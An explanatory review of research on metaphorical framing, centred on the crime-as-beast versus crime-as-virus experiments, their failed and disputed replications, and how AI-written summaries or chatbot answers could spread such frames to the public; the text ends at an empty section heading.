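# Metaphor framing by AI systems and its effect on public opinion

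## What is a metaphorical frame, and how could an AI system spread one?

A metaphorical frame describes a public issue in terms of something else, such as crime as a beast or the economy as a sick patient. It draws attention to some causes and remedies and away from others. Linguists, psychologists and political scientists have studied such frames for decades, mostly in speeches and newspapers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write part of what people read about politics. If a widely used model often used the same metaphor, a great many readers would encounter it, and most of them probably wouldn't notice. It is harder to determine whether the metaphor would change what they want governments to do.

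### The economy as weather, and as a patient

When a news report describes a recession as a storm, the economy is the target domain, the issue under discussion. Weather is the source domain, the thing the issue is described as. Readers know that nobody can cause or stop a storm, and that sensible people take shelter until it passes. Applied to the economy, this knowledge suggests that nobody is to blame for the recession and that the government should help people wait it out. Such a conclusion, which the metaphor suggests without anyone arguing for it, is called an entailment.

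Now suppose the report gives the same unemployment figures but describes the economy as a patient in intensive care. Patients have doctors, so it seems that somebody should make a diagnosis and start treatment, perhaps a painful one, and waiting looks negligent.

A metaphor's entailments are less fixed than this makes them look. In its advice on how to talk about the economy, Sightline (2011), an American advocacy group, grouped the living body with water and weather. People assume that a body heals by itself, so the metaphor implies that the economy should be left alone, whereas a machine needs maintenance and a responsible operator. The patient metaphor has the opposite implication, although it draws on nearly the same source domain. The implication depends on whether the reader pictures a healthy body mending a scratch or a sick one with an infection. Sightline was giving messaging advice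 and had no experiment behind this particular contrast, but the ambiguity is real. Researchers therefore have to ask people which policy a metaphor suggests to them, because they can't work it out by reasoning alone.

Some entailments would surprise the person who chose the metaphor. Politicians often compare the US federal budget to a household's, usually to argue for thrift. *Metaphorical Accounting* (2017) found that people who read this comparison considered a presidential candidate's personal finances more relevant, and the researchers replicated the result in a larger, preregistered study. An AI system that repeats a familiar comparison could spread a side effect like this one without anyone planning it.

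### Do people reason through metaphors?

Most of this work is based on conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist Lakoff and the philosopher Johnson set out in *Metaphors we live by* (2003, first published in 1980). They argued that metaphor is first a feature of thought and only then of language, and that "human thought processes are largely metaphorical". Their standard example is argument as war. English speakers attack positions, defend claims and shoot down objections, and Lakoff and Johnson held that people also act this way when they argue. They plan strategies, treat the other person as an opponent, and win or lose. Lakoff and Johnson asked the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, with the participants as performers aiming at balance, and suggested that we might not call what those people do arguing.

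Their account of entailment is more exact than the everyday one above. If time is money, then time is a limited resource, as money is, and therefore a valuable commodity. That chain explains why people "spend" time, "run out of" it and "thank" others for it. The mapping is always partial, though. Unlike money, hours put into a failed project can't be recovered, and there are no time banks. A metaphor also hides whatever doesn't fit it. Someone absorbed in attacking an opponent's position in an argument easily forgets that the opponent is giving up time to try to reach mutual understanding.

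Lakoff and Johnson drew mainly on lists of ordinary expressions, which show that English speakers talk about arguments in the vocabulary of war. The claim that matters for public opinion is that changing the metaphor a reader sees changes which policy they prefer, and the lists don't show this.

That claim depends on much less than the full theory. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a long review of the experimental literature, describes a more modest mechanism. Readers build a mental model of the situation in a text and use memory to fill the gaps that any text leaves. A metaphor supplies a ready-made structure for filling them, with parts, causes and usual responses. On this account, metaphors should matter most when the issue is abstract and hazy and the source domain is familiar. The best-known test described a city's crime as either a beast or a virus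 and asked readers what the city should do.

### The four jobs of a frame

"Frame" has a wider meaning than "metaphor", and the usual definition comes from the political scientist Robert Entman. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice, understand or remember. A frame can do four things:

- define a problem
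- identify its cause
- pass a moral judgement
- recommend a remedy

His example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. It presented certain civil wars as problems, with communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not include all four elements. Describing the economy as a patient defines a problem (illness) and suggests a remedy (treatment), but it leaves the cause open and assigns no blame unless the writer adds that the patient lived recklessly.

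Two of Entman's observations also apply to AI systems. First, he wrote that communicators make framing judgements consciously or unconsciously, so a frame in a text doesn't prove that anyone intended to persuade. Second, a frame may not influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to the text. Someone with firm views on civil liberties, for example, may reject mandatory AIDS testing even when a pollster presents it purely as a public health measure. Counting metaphors in AI output therefore can't, by itself, show an effect on opinion.

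### Wording that is not metaphor

Researchers have also tested several neighbouring kinds of wording, and it is easy to borrow their results for metaphor without noticing.

A contested label is a politically loaded term that need not be metaphorical. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study in which American participants rated their feelings, from extremely cold to extremely warm, towards people living in the country without authorisation. Participants who saw "illegal aliens", "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented aliens" gave colder ratings than those who saw "undocumented immigrants" or "noncitizens". These labels work through their associations, whereas a reader who sees a "flood" of migrants has to understand migration as some other kind of thing. The study measured feelings towards a group rather than policy preferences. Flusberg and colleagues say that some metaphors could equally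 well count as labels.

Gain-or-loss wording presents the same odds in two ways. Entman and the Flusberg review both recount the classic experiment, in which an unusual disease threatens to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Others saw the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, and 78% took the gamble. Because the two versions are logically equivalent, many researchers took the result as a sign of irrationality. But calling the economy a storm and calling it a patient are different claims about what it is like, so a reader who responds differently to them may be sensible.

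Selecting facts is the hardest to separate from framing, since Entman's definition of framing includes it. A report that gives the number of burglaries but omits that the number is falling changes what the reader knows. Here, a framing effect means the difference that the frame alone makes to readers' answers when the facts are held constant. If an AI summary omits a policy's cost and calls the policy a "crusade", and readers then like the policy more, nobody can tell how much of the change is due to the metaphor.

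### A few words, or the whole story

Metaphorical frames come in two sizes. A word-level frame consists of a few metaphorical words in an otherwise unchanged text. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) used a fictional newspaper opinion piece urging the United Nations to intervene between two invented countries. Depending on the version, the piece said the entire region would be "trapped", "entangled" or "involved" in war. "Trapped" is a conventional metaphor that people barely notice. The researchers chose "entangled" as a fresher use of the same idea and "involved" as the literal control. In the first experiment, the metaphorical phrases made up 6.9% of a 310-word text. Because the versions differed so little, there are few possible explanations for any difference between their readers.

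A concept-level metaphor frame is a whole account organised around a metaphorical idea, whether or not it uses metaphorical words. The usual example is election coverage that treats the election as a contest. If a journalist reports that a senator slipped two points in the polls and then announced a childcare plan, hoping to win back suburban voters before a rival did, the report uses this frame even without the word "race". The frame would be absent if the journalist instead covered who would qualify for the plan and what it would cost.

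These two reports also contain different information. Concept-level frames overlap with the selection of facts, so when one changes readers' opinions, the metaphor is only one possible cause. A search for metaphorical vocabulary will also miss these frames. This is a problem with AI systems, because a model that writes a whole answer can organise the whole account around such a frame.

### How a metaphor could get from a model to the public

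An AI system could spread a metaphor through summaries, news commentary or conversation. When a model summarizes an article or a set of search results, the summary can be compared with the original. A change of framing between the two is a frame shift, as when the article says shoplifting rose and the summary says it is spreading like an infection. When a model drafts an explainer or an opinion piece, it supplies the framing from scratch, though an editor may review the draft before readers see it. In conversation, a user who asks a chatbot why rents are high, and then what the city should do about it, gets the explanation and the proposed solution from the same source, and a metaphor in the first answer can carry over into the second.

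The metaphor could come from an operator, such as a campaign or a company, that deliberately instructs the model to use it. Flusberg and colleagues note that researchers have already used language models to generate persuasive political advertisements at scale, tailored to small groups of recipients. The metaphor could also be a habit the model learned in training. Models learn from human text, which is full of stock metaphors, and a model may favour some of them without anybody having decided that it should. The model may also repeat a metaphor from the user's question. For example, if someone asks how to fight the "plague" of shoplifting, the answer may also call shoplifting a plague.

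It should be possible to tell these origins apart. A metaphor that comes from an operator's instructions should disappear when the same model runs without them. A trained habit should appear even when the question is neutral, and an echo should appear or disappear depending on the wording of the input. A chatbot that echoes a user's own metaphor may reinforce it but doesn't introduce that user to a new one, while a summary that echoes its source can spread the metaphor to people who would never have read the original.

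### Measuring a small change

The simplest measure of a framing effect is a difference in percentage points. In the disease problem, 72% chose the certain option under one wording and 22% under the other, a difference of 50 points. Metaphors have far smaller effects. Ahrens and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, call their persuasive effects statistically small and uneven.

Many studies use rating scales instead of choices, and researchers then usually report Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual answers. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100, individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a metaphor raises the average from 50 to 55, then d is 5/25, or 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and exactly half the public favours a measure.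 A shift of 0.2 would raise support to about 58%, and a shift of 0.1 would raise it to about 54%. The smaller shift would still decide a close referendum, but it is hard to detect in an experiment.

Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size. By the usual standards, a comparison of two groups needs roughly 390 people in each for a four-in-five chance of detecting a d of 0.2, and nearly 1,600 in each for a d of 0.1. The first experiment by Ahrens and colleagues had about 110 readers per version, which gives a simple comparison of two versions about a one-in-three chance of detecting a d of 0.2. A null result from a study of that size is weak evidence of no effect. A positive result also needs caution, because when power is low, the estimates that reach statistical significance are mostly overestimates.

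### What would have to be true

For AI metaphors to affect public opinion, AI text has to use the frame more often than what people would otherwise have read, readers have to respond to it, and rival frames must not cancel the response. The average effect depends on the difference in frequency multiplied by the size of the response. In a hypothetical case, 30% of AI answers about crime use a beast metaphor, compared with 20% of the newspaper articles they replace, and the metaphor shifts the opinions of those who read it by 4 percentage points. The average shift among all readers of those answers is then 10% of 4 points, or 0.4 points. The shift would be larger if AI systems used the metaphor much more often, or if readers saw it every day and repeated exposure had a cumulative effect.

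The presence of rival frames is the easiest condition to misjudge. A reader who gets the storm metaphor from a chatbot and the patient metaphor from a newspaper may end up with roughly the opinion they started with. But disagreement in a text doesn't prove that it contains rival frames. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Elites argued fiercely over that choice, while negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait stayed outside the frame. An AI answer could likewise list arguments for and against more police, with every argument on both sides resting on the metaphor of crime as a beast.

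## What did the crime-as-beast and crime-as-virus experiments find?

Before testing whether a metaphor changes what people want done about crime, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) ran a norming study, a separate survey of how people understand an experiment's materials. As they report in *Metaphors We Think With*, they asked 28 people to imagine either a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one, and to describe the best response. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to trace its source and stop it from spreading, for example with a vaccine or hygiene campaigns. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If readers apply these ideas to crime, they should favour social reform after reading the virus metaphor and police and prisons after reading the beast metaphor.

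### A crime report in two versions

In the first experiment, 485 students at Stanford or the University of California, Merced, read a short report about crime in Addison, a fictional city. For half of them, the report opened with "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and later described crime as "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that crime was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The facts were the same in both versions. Reported crimes had risen from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500.

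The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties, new jails) and reform (fixing the economy, improving education, looking for root causes). Most students in both groups proposed enforcement: 74% of those who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. If opinions follow a bell curve, this gap corresponds to a Cohen's d of a little under 0.5, which is conventionally considered a medium effect.

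Four more experiments varied the design, with participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The percentages below are the shares of answers that favoured enforcement.

| Where the metaphor appeared | Participants | Task | Beast | Virus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several phrases in the report | 485 | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 253 | Propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
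| One word before the report, none in it | 236 | Propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | 178 | Choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence | 172 | Choose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

In the one-word version, participants read otherwise identical texts that began "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or "Crime is a virus ravaging the city of Addison". Nearly a third of them proposed only more police, which was ambiguous because police can deter crime as well as punish it. So Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked what a police officer's role was and used the replies to reclassify these answers. The gap in support for enforcement then grew from 17 percentage points to 22, with 59% favoring it under the beast metaphor and 37% under the virus metaphor.

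The researchers tested whether the word "beast" simply makes people think of hunting and cages, whatever it describes. Participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that opened "Crime is ravaging the city of Addison". The two groups proposed enforcement equally often. This is good evidence that association alone doesn't produce a 17-point gap, but the margin of error was about 13 points either way, so association could still account for some of it.

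### Why the position of the metaphor might matter

In the last two experiments, participants chose one of four topics to investigate before advising the city: schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police, or prisons. A metaphor in the first sentence made an 18-point difference to their choices, but one in the last sentence made no detectable difference, even though participants had read it moments before choosing.

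Thibodeau and Boroditsky attribute this to assimilation, in which readers who see the metaphor early use it to interpret what follows. The Addison text had many phrases that fit either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened", which could describe a wall or an immune system. Readers who see the metaphor only at the end have already interpreted these phrases some other way. If the metaphor merely brought a stored set of ideas to mind, it should have worked best when readers had just seen it. The researchers compare their result to an older finding that people understand and remember a vague description of washing clothes better when they know the topic beforehand.

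The account is plausible, but nobody asked the readers what they took "defense systems" to mean. Readers may also have made up their minds before the last sentence, or skimmed it. The result for the metaphor's position is also imprecise, because the data are compatible with a late metaphor shifting choices by as much as 9 points in the expected direction.

The ambiguous phrases also complicate the claim that one word was enough. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found no effect of either metaphor in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, and they pointed out that "in good shape", "succumbed to" and "regain its strength" are themselves metaphors that can extend the opening one. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) attributed that null result to an outdated coding of one answer option, but said they had included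 such phrases deliberately. The versions therefore differed by only one word, but the rest of the paragraph could reinforce it. On the assimilation account, the same word at the top of a plainly written AI summary should have less effect.

### Choosing from a list

People who propose their own solution may just write down whatever comes to mind first. Voters more often judge proposals that somebody else has drafted. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave participants a fixed list:

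- more street patrols
- longer prison sentences
- education reform and after-school programmes
- welfare programmes and job creation
- neighbourhood watches and community outreach (in Experiments 3 and 4 only)

The 226 participants in Experiment 1 read about two officials, one who called crime a beast and one who called it a virus, and guessed which of the first four policies each official supported. They chose an enforcement policy for the beast official 87% of the time and for the virus official 40% of the time, so people agree much less about what the virus metaphor implies than the small 2011 norming study had suggested.

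Experiments 2 to 4 had 415, 171 and 353 participants. Each person read the one-word version with either the beast or the virus metaphor, then ranked or selected policies. The share who put an enforcement policy first was 10, 13 and 11 percentage points higher with the beast metaphor than with the virus metaphor. In the pooled data, 42% of people given the beast metaphor put enforcement first, compared with 31% of those given the virus metaphor, an effect size of about d = 0.3.

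That is good evidence of a difference, though 11 points may be an overestimate. If the true gap were 11 points in every experiment, the one with 171 people would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it, and the chance of all three reaching statistical significance would have been a little under 20%.

Overall support for enforcement also varied widely, from 19% in Experiment 2 to 39% in Experiment 4 and 76% in Experiment 3. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point to the extra option, which they counted as enforcement, and to more conservative participants in the later experiments. Neither factor explains why Experiments 3 and 4 differed so much when they offered the same five policies. Because each experiment compared its own two groups, these differences don't undermine the framing effect. But they are several times as large as the effect, so a single percentage from any of these experiments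 is a poor guide to what the public wants.

### Republicans, and a comparison that did not last

In 2011 the researchers reported that the metaphors shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only about 8. National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* reported that metaphors can polarise opinion far more than political leanings do. In the 2013 data, however, the gap between the parties was about twice as large as the metaphor's 11-point effect, with 55% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats putting enforcement first.

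The metaphors also seemed to sway Republicans less. In 2013 the beast metaphor raised support for enforcement by 12 points among Democrats and 13 among Independents, while among Republicans support was 3 points lower. With only 155 Republicans in the three experiments, this difference was not statistically significant. It became significant when Thibodeau and Boroditsky added two of their 2011 experiments, but they had first noticed the pattern in those experiments, so the pooled result isn't an independent confirmation.

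They favor the explanation that Republicans had firmer views on crime over the idea that Republicans resist framing in general. They cite a study in which calling a carbon charge an "offset" instead of a "tax" led many Republicans to support it, while Democrats supported it under either name. Their explanation fits Entman's observation that people with settled views can reject a frame. It would also mean that a metaphor's average effect depends on the reader and the issue.

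### Was the influence covert?

In the first experiment the students also underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 15 of the 485, or 3%, underlined the metaphor. Most chose the crime figures, which were identical in both versions and so can't explain the difference between the groups. In the later experiments of 2011, 7%, 15% and 10% named the metaphor, and 3% did in the 2013 experiment that included the question.

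This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question asked for the *most* influential part. A student influenced mostly by the 500 murders and slightly by the beast metaphor would have answered honestly by underlining the murders. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also noted that people might cite statistics to seem rational, so in Experiments 3 and 4 they asked participants to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". About 47% remembered the metaphor or something close to it. Of those who remembered, 54% had chosen a policy that matched their metaphor, compared with 56% of those who had forgotten. Without any framing effect, both figures should be about 50%.

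The researchers concluded that metaphors can work even when they "slip by unnoticed", but a person can notice a word and forget it a minute later. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review, Newell and Shanks (2014) set out four standards for a test of awareness. It should be reliable, meaning that a wish to look good doesn't distort it, and it should ask about the information that drove the decision. It should also come during the decision or immediately afterwards and give people good cues for remembering. The fill-in-the-blank question supplies a good cue, but participants answered it after the report had disappeared and they had finished weighing the policies. Steen and colleagues also noted that later recall may be a poor measure of a word's effect during reading.

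The underlining question may not meet the standard of asking about what drove the decision. Newell and Shanks discuss an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings, tended to pick the one on the right, and said they had chosen it for its quality. This is usually taken to show that position influenced them unconsciously. But if they compared the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one whenever it was no worse, they were judging quality, and position only set the order. Likewise, someone who reads about a beast may come to think that dangerous people are on the loose and that the police should catch them. That person can be aware of this belief and report it accurately without knowing that the first sentence helped produce it.

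A statistical problem also affects studies that pick out participants who fail an awareness test and then show that they were influenced anyway, as Shanks (2016) explains in *Regressive research*. Every such test contains error, so some aware people will fail it, and their answers will make the "unaware" group look influenced. In a simulation of 200 people, those who scored zero or below on awareness still averaged 64 on the measure of influence, compared with 101 for the whole group.

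The crime studies also found no difference between people who remembered the metaphor and people who forgot it, which Shanks's argument about selection doesn't explain by itself. But he warns against reading much into a null result from a weak test, and this test was weak because it appears to rest only on the 353 people in Experiment 4. The difference was 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later repeated the comparison with 1,123 people, 65% of whom recalled the metaphor, and again found no sign that remembering mattered. That is considerably better evidence, though it still tested memory after the decision.

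Readers seldom credit the metaphor with influencing them, and it still seems to influence those who forget it. It is unknown whether those readers noticed it while reading. Because readers seldom credit the metaphor, asking them is a bad way to check whether an AI system's metaphors sway people.

### What the design leaves out

None of these experiments included a neutral version of the report alongside the two metaphors, so an 18-point gap could mean that the beast metaphor made people more likely to propose enforcement, that the virus metaphor made them less likely to, or both. The synonym experiment offers a rough baseline, because its report contained neither word. About 64% of its participants proposed enforcement, between the 71% and 54% in the one-word experiment. That suggests both metaphors had some effect, but the synonym experiment's participants were recruited separately and had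 just been thinking about beasts or viruses.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky object that no wording is neutral. When they asked 248 people to rate how severe each description made crime seem, "a problem" averaged 58 on a scale of about 100 points, while "a beast" and "a virus" averaged 80 and 78. "A horrific problem" matched the metaphors on severity but struck people as a much more ordinary phrase. They are right that replacing a metaphor with "a problem" also changes how severe crime seems. Still, an AI system's metaphor will often replace ordinary prose that is itself not perfectly neutral. Comparing two metaphors can't show how much difference that replacement makes, and will overstate it if the metaphors push opinion in opposite directions.

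The researchers also didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand. They reasonably argue that random assignment makes the groups comparable, and that people who have just stated a view may stick to it for consistency. But without an earlier answer, nobody can tell whether the metaphor changed readers' existing opinions or gave them an opinion about a city they had never heard of, which is probably easier.

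No one contacted the participants again after the experiments. The online studies took about five or six minutes, so the results describe opinions formed moments after reading. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that the effect might build up over time if people look for information that fits the metaphor, but their participants only picked a topic and never received anything to read about it.

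## Did the crime findings replicate?

Steen and colleagues, metaphor researchers in Amsterdam, ran the one-word crime experiment four times in 2013 and 2014 and reported no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that the effect reappeared when they reclassified one of the five policies from enforcement to reform. A German team then reported a successful replication. All three teams made their data public, so anyone can redo the basic arithmetic, which supports each team's claims less than its abstract suggests.

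### A neutral text and a question beforehand

To fill two gaps in the original design, Steen and colleagues added a version of the report that opened with "Crime is a problem" and, in their first two experiments, asked for people's policy preferences before the reading as well as after it. They also rewrote the rest of the report in plainer language, to test whether phrases such as "in good shape" had strengthened the metaphor's effect. The plain version described Addison as having been "secure" and said its "measures to maintain security" had become less successful. Each of the three openings came with either the original continuation or the plain one.

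Participants ranked the five policies from the later 2013 experiments. The researchers counted how many of a person's top two were enforcement measures, which gives a score from 0 to 2. Like Thibodeau and Boroditsky in 2013, they counted neighbourhood watches as enforcement. These were the average scores after reading:

| Experiment | Participants | City and language | Beast | Problem | Virus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
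| 1 | 253 | Almere, Dutch | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 259 | Addison, English | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 252 | Addison, English | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1,026 | Addison, English | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The beast score is never above the virus score, although the original finding predicts that beast readers score highest and virus readers lowest. The neutral text's score doesn't fall between the two in any experiment that separates them. The plain continuation also made no detectable difference.

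By the team's calculation, each of the first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but only a 27% or 28% chance of detecting a small one. An 80% chance of detecting a small effect required at least 967 people, so the team ran a fourth experiment with 1,026. Its two metaphor groups had about 350 readers each, enough to detect an effect of the size reported in 2013 nearly every time.

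Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected to the scoring, arguing that people probably think hardest about their first choice and that an analysis built for continuous measurements doesn't suit a score that can only be 0, 1 or 2. The objection is fair, but Steen and colleagues had also analysed first choices alone and found the same result. In Experiment 4, 53% of beast readers put an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% of virus readers and 56% of those who read about a problem. The margin of error on the gap between beast and virus is about 7 points either way. By this measure, the experiment rules out the 11-point effect of 2013 but does not rule out an effect of up to about 5 points.

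Support for enforcement rose after people read the report. In the first experiment, the share who put an enforcement measure first rose from 58% before reading to 80% afterwards, and in the second from 34% to 58%. Steen and colleagues concluded that reading about crime pushes people towards enforcement whatever the metaphor. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Before reading, participants judged the policies for the ten largest cities in their country, but afterwards they judged them for a single city with surging crime. The question had therefore changed too, and no comparison group answered both questions without reading the report. Some people may also have moved towards neighbourhood watches, which the team counted as enforcement. Still, both shifts were more than 20 points, far larger than any difference between the metaphors in these experiments. If AI summaries have a similar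 effect, leading with rising crime figures could matter much more than choosing between "beast" and "virus".

### Is a neighbourhood watch enforcement or reform?

The disputed policy was "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach." Neighbourhood watches sound like surveillance, while outreach sounds like social work. For their 2013 paper, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to rate five policies from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement). This one averaged 58.7, but when they repeated the survey in 2014, its average was 36.7. Ratings of the other four policies hardly changed. The 2014 participants also matched neighbourhood watches to the virus metaphor more often than to the beast metaphor.

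The researchers took this as a real change in opinion, noting that the economic crisis was at its height during their early studies and that race and policing became major news in 2013 and 2014. They may be right, but the earlier rating came from only 35 people and had a margin of error of about 9 points, so it was never clear that they saw neighbourhood watches as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had themselves suggested in 2013 that neighbourhood watches might be a more balanced approach.

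Either way, the 2014 survey is the better guide to what people meant when they chose neighbourhood watches in 2014. It had 242 participants and took place within months of the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues, who had reused the old coding. Much of the original evidence is also unaffected by the dispute, because neither the 2011 experiments nor the second experiment of 2013 offered neighbourhood watches as an option.

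### The same answers, counted three ways

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined two sets of answers. One came from the 350 people in Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment who had read the original report with one of the two metaphors. The other came from 526 new participants of their own. Here is what the 876 people chose first, and what happens to the share favouring enforcement as the treatment of neighbourhood watches changes:

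| | Beast (423 readers) | Virus (453 readers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare programmes and jobs | 23.9% | 17.9% |
| Education and after-school programmes | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Street patrols | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Prison sentences | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Neighbourhood watches and outreach | 20.3% | 31.6% |
| **Enforcement, with watches counted as enforcement** | 54.4% | 61.1% |
| **Enforcement, with watches counted as reform** | 34.0% | 29.6% |
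| **Enforcement, among people who chose another policy** | 42.7% | 43.2% |

With the old coding, people who read the virus metaphor look tougher on crime by nearly 7 points, the reverse of the prediction. Applying the new coding to the same answers makes those who read the beast metaphor look tougher, by between 4 and 5 points.

The difference disappears in the last row, which drops the ambiguous policy altogether, and this shows how much the recoded result depends on that one policy. But the last row can't show that the metaphor had no effect, because it selects people by the very answer the metaphor may have influenced. Suppose that, without the metaphor's influence, 40 of 100 virus readers would choose enforcement and 60 would choose jobs or schools, and that the metaphor moves ten of those 60 to neighbourhood watches. Dropping everyone who chose watches leaves 40 enforcement answers out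 of 90, or 44%. The virus group now looks more enforcement-minded, although nobody in it moved towards enforcement.

The results for individual policies confirm this. Virus readers chose neighbourhood watches 11 points more often than beast readers did, the only difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing five policies. Beast readers chose patrols somewhat more often, as predicted. Contrary to the prediction, they also chose welfare and jobs 6 points more often, although people in the 2014 survey rated that policy the most reform-oriented of the five. Both of these differences could easily be due to chance.

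Thibodeau and Boroditsky have one result that doesn't depend on any coding. A test of all five policies at once showed that the two groups distributed their choices differently (p = .003). If the metaphor had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.3% of the time, well below the conventional 5% threshold for significance. This is decent evidence that one word changed which policy some people chose, but weaker evidence that it pushed them towards enforcement or reform, because the test doesn't measure direction.

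### What the p-values tested

Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported an effect of the metaphor in the recoded data, with p = .041. A plain comparison of 34.0% with 29.6% gives a p-value of about .16. The lower p-value comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences at once. Their model included age, sex, political party and which experiment a person took part in, and it allowed the metaphor's effect to differ between men and women.

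Because the model includes an interaction between metaphor and gender, the coefficient for the metaphor describes only the reference group, here women. For women, the virus metaphor lowered the log-odds of choosing enforcement by 0.474. For men, the model adds 0.478, which leaves an effect of almost zero. The difference between the sexes wasn't statistically significant, so this is no reason to think that crime metaphors work only on women. But the paper presents p = .041 as a test of the metaphor's effect on readers in general, when it tests the effect only on women.

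The researchers had also used a stepwise procedure, which tries many combinations of terms and keeps the one that fits best. P-values calculated afterward tend to be too low because they don't account for this search. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats published psychology studies, calls the simplest calculation that properly tests a study's main claim the "Simplest Valid Analysis" and notes that papers sometimes report complex analyses without it. In this case, that calculation is a comparison of two percentages.

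The old coding should be treated the same way. A plain comparison using it gives p of about .04 for an effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted, so someone who stopped there could have published a paper claiming that crime metaphors backfire.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment without the ambiguous policy, asking 521 new participants to choose between street patrols and education reform. Of those who read about a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about a virus. The reported p-value of .039 comes from testing whether more than half of all participants chose the policy that matched their metaphor. That benchmark is slightly too low. Patrols were more popular overall, and the reported figures imply that the beast group was larger (about 287 people against 234), so slightly more than half would be expected to match even if the metaphor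 had no effect. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about .08.

It would be wrong to call that a failure, and the experiment is still the best evidence in the reply.

Both options were unambiguous, and the answers needed no recoding. The gap of about 7.5 points was in the predicted direction, but its margin of error is about 8.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 16 points.

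### The German replication

In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the first experiment, which used an open question. They gave a German translation on paper to 122 people, nearly all students, and analysed the responses of the 115 who made a concrete suggestion. Half of the participants read a simile ("crime is like a virus") instead of a metaphor, which made no overall difference.

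Many people proposed enforcement and reform in equal measure:

| | Reform | Enforcement | Both equally | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beast | 25 | 19 | 13 | 57 |
| Virus | 31 | 10 | 17 | 58 |

In the original experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky split such mixed answers, adding half a point to each side. Christmann and Göhring left them out, arguing that splitting so many would blur the difference between the categories. This removed 30 of the 115 participants. Among the other 85, 43% of beast readers and 24% of virus readers proposed enforcement, a gap of 19 points, close to the original 18. The researchers reported p = .034 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test gives about .07.

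Splitting the mixed answers as in 2011 shrinks the gap to 13 points (45% against 32%), which Christmann and Göhring acknowledged was no longer statistically significant. Excluding people based on their answers also causes the problem described above for neighbourhood watches, since a metaphor could turn a one-sided answer into a mixed one.

The study was also small for its purpose. Christmann and Göhring calculated that they needed only 88 participants because they assumed an effect considerably larger than the original. An 80% chance of detecting the original 18-point gap would have required about 220. They worried that a very large sample might make chance differences significant, but sample size doesn't change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. Their results are consistent with an effect as large as the original and almost as consistent with no effect at all.

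They nevertheless write in their abstract that they replicated the main effect, and that is the claim that others repeat. The entry for Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 paper in the online replication atlas run by FORRT, an academic network for open research, lists one replication and marks it "successful", with a note that this outcome was "read from the abstract". The entry doesn't list the four Dutch experiments. FORRT cautions that a missing record only means that nobody has indexed an attempt yet, but a reader who checks only this entry would conclude that every attempt to replicate the finding had succeeded.

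AI papers differ in how they describe the crime findings. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites the 2011 experiments for the claim that a single metaphorical word can powerfully influence how people try to solve social problems. *When People are Floods* (2025), which uses language models to study metaphors about immigration, more accurately describes the experimental results as mixed and sometimes irreplicable, and cites Steen and colleagues alongside the original study.

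### Do more metaphors have more effect?

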